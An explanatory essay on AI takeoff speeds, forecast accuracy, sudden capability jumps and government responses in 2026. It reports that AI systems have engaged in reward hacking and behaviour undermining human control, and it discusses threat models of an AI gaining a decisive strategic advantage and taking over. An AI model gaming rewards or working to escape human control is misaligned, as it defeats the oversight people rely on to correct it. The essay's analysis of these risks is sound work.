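How early outsiders see the danger depends on whether software or the physical world changes first. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) contrasts two views of what follows once AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. On the fast view, AI improves its own software to far beyond human level within months, while physical technology hardly changes. New weapons and machines come after that, but very quickly. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also needs robots and factories, so people would see unusual changes in the physical world before AI could fully automate science.

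Someone watching factories and growth figures would therefore get useful warning on the slow view and almost none on the fast one. In the fast case, most of the evidence would be inside a few companies, which sometimes use their best models privately for months. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence. If outsiders learned of a model three months late, they would lose a quarter of a 12-month warning.

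The companies might not recognise the danger either. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The tests are also falling behind. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

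### How good have the forecasts been?

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was half her forecast with ten months of the year left. On 5 March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

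In November, METR reported a figure of about 40 hours, or one working week. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast may have been better than she thought in March.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August 2025, after GPT-5 turned out to be less of an advance than he had thought possible, he lowered this to 15%. By April 2026 he had raised it to just under 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

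Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast for time horizons on METR's tasks was too slow. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days from GPT-5's level, reaching a working week around July 2027, but METR reported that level eight months before that. His forecast for work inside AI companies may prove too fast. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take one of a company's own research engineers a full day. OpenAI's agents recently completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

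The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published its revisions more regularly than most forecasters. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

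In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and wrote that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Twelve weeks later, METR's study of Anthropic led them to revise their forecast substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather do its research with only that AI than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

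In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had put his 50% point for this milestone at the end of 2028, which was 28 months away. By November, the whole group thought it would probably come within 14 months. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's figures implied. Most of the estimated warning time disappeared because the group learned something about how fast one company was moving, even though no public score had jumped by much.

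Errors like these are fairly common even when progress is smooth. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

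Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. In the earlier example, a doubling time halfway between 7 and 3.6 months would put the one-month horizon 18 months away. If the faster trend continued, the horizon would arrive after 12 months, so a planner who relied on this sensible compromise would have six months less warning than expected, even though both trends were smooth.

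People who have seen the same record still disagree widely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

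The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that their best arguments are about how fast and how large the changes will be, not their direction. If he is right, sceptics and alarmed forecasters mainly disagree about how much time is left.

### Smooth scores, sudden results

Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Each of these seven famous problems carries a $1 million prize. An OpenAI system solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

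In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Steady gains in ability can produce a sudden run of results like this. Suppose there are 10,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and AI can solve every problem below its level. Its level rises by one standard deviation every five months.

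| Month | AI's level, in standard deviations below the average problem | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 228 |
| 15 | 1 | 1,587 |

The AI improves by the same amount in every row, but someone who counted only solved problems would see none for a long time, then a few curiosities, then a rapid increase.

Warning signs preceded the Navier–Stokes result. According to Williams, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025, fourteen months before the Navier–Stokes result. Its score on FrontierMath then rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

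But people also had to know what those scores implied. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. No AI had crossed that gap, so nobody could tell from the scores how wide it was.

Dangerous capabilities have the same problem. A company can track a steadily rising hacking score without knowing which score is enough to take over a well-defended network. Mathematicians learned where their threshold was when AI passed it, which hurt no one, but nobody could safely find the threshold for a takeover that way.

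### Does the danger need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They divide AI development into the time before any AI could take over if it tried and the time after. Developers can test safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it is in flight.

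Even if capabilities improve smoothly, some system is the first that could succeed in gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and no system tested before it was in that position. A slightly weaker system might behave well only because an attempt to gain that advantage would fail.

Critics reply that developers can still learn from weaker systems. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks its argument depends more on a sudden explosion in ability than its authors admit. If progress is gradual, the last systems too weak to gain a decisive advantage are much like the first ones that could, and developers can study how the weaker ones fail.

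The record gives the critics some support. Researchers had long worried that training AI agents to maximize reward, as developers do, could lead the agents to undermine human control. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that recent incidents suggest the problem is real. The systems that revealed it were too weak to take over, so this is the kind of lesson the critics have in mind.

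It is less clear how well such lessons will apply to more capable AI. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

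Lessons also go out of date. If a safety study takes six months and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the best models can do tasks 1.8 times as long when the study ends as when it began. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 3.2, and with 1.8 months it is about 10. The critics' reply is therefore much stronger if progress is slow as well as smooth.

### Why is a leading gradualist worried?

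Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual progress, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. On 9 September he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He cautioned that these were his beliefs and didn't come from a precise or stable model.

By 16 November, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down. If the two takeover estimates refer to the same kind of event, the rise from 4% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about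 a month and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

Christiano has long expected AI to speed up its own development, so this isn't a conversion to Yudkowsky's late threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's picture remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016, except for the timing. In September Christiano wrote that the six months after AI fully automates its own research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would be almost 20 times the earlier pace. Progress could be continuous from week to week and still look like a jump to a government that reviews its policy once a year. Christiano sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

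His new estimate also weakens one of the most reassuring parts of gradualism. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. If a takeover happened within the next year, it would probably come without the warning of rapid economic growth, as Yudkowsky predicted.

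Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, and that they should stop now rather than wait for clearer evidence. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. If the companies slowed down only once the danger was obvious, a rival could steal their methods and carry on. He admits that few people share this view.

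### How quickly have governments acted?

The US government acted within days when it could use powers it already had. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

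A check before release would miss much of the danger if a company used its best model mainly for its own research. Outsiders also learn little from the check if they can't see how it works. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Kokotajlo took the warnings directly to Congress on 30 September, testifying to a Senate subcommittee that handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, according to the AI Futures Project.

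New international agreements take much longer. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in that year, from one working week to about ten. At the old pace, they would reach only a little over three weeks by the deadline, still short of the one-month mark.

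British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a similar appeal on 30 November, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December report in Business Quarter.

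Companies could move faster than any of these processes. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, and it would need no treaty. But he thinks security might take 6 to 12 months, which is about as long as Chinese developers have usually needed to pass an American record. If they kept going, they could catch up before the pause ended.
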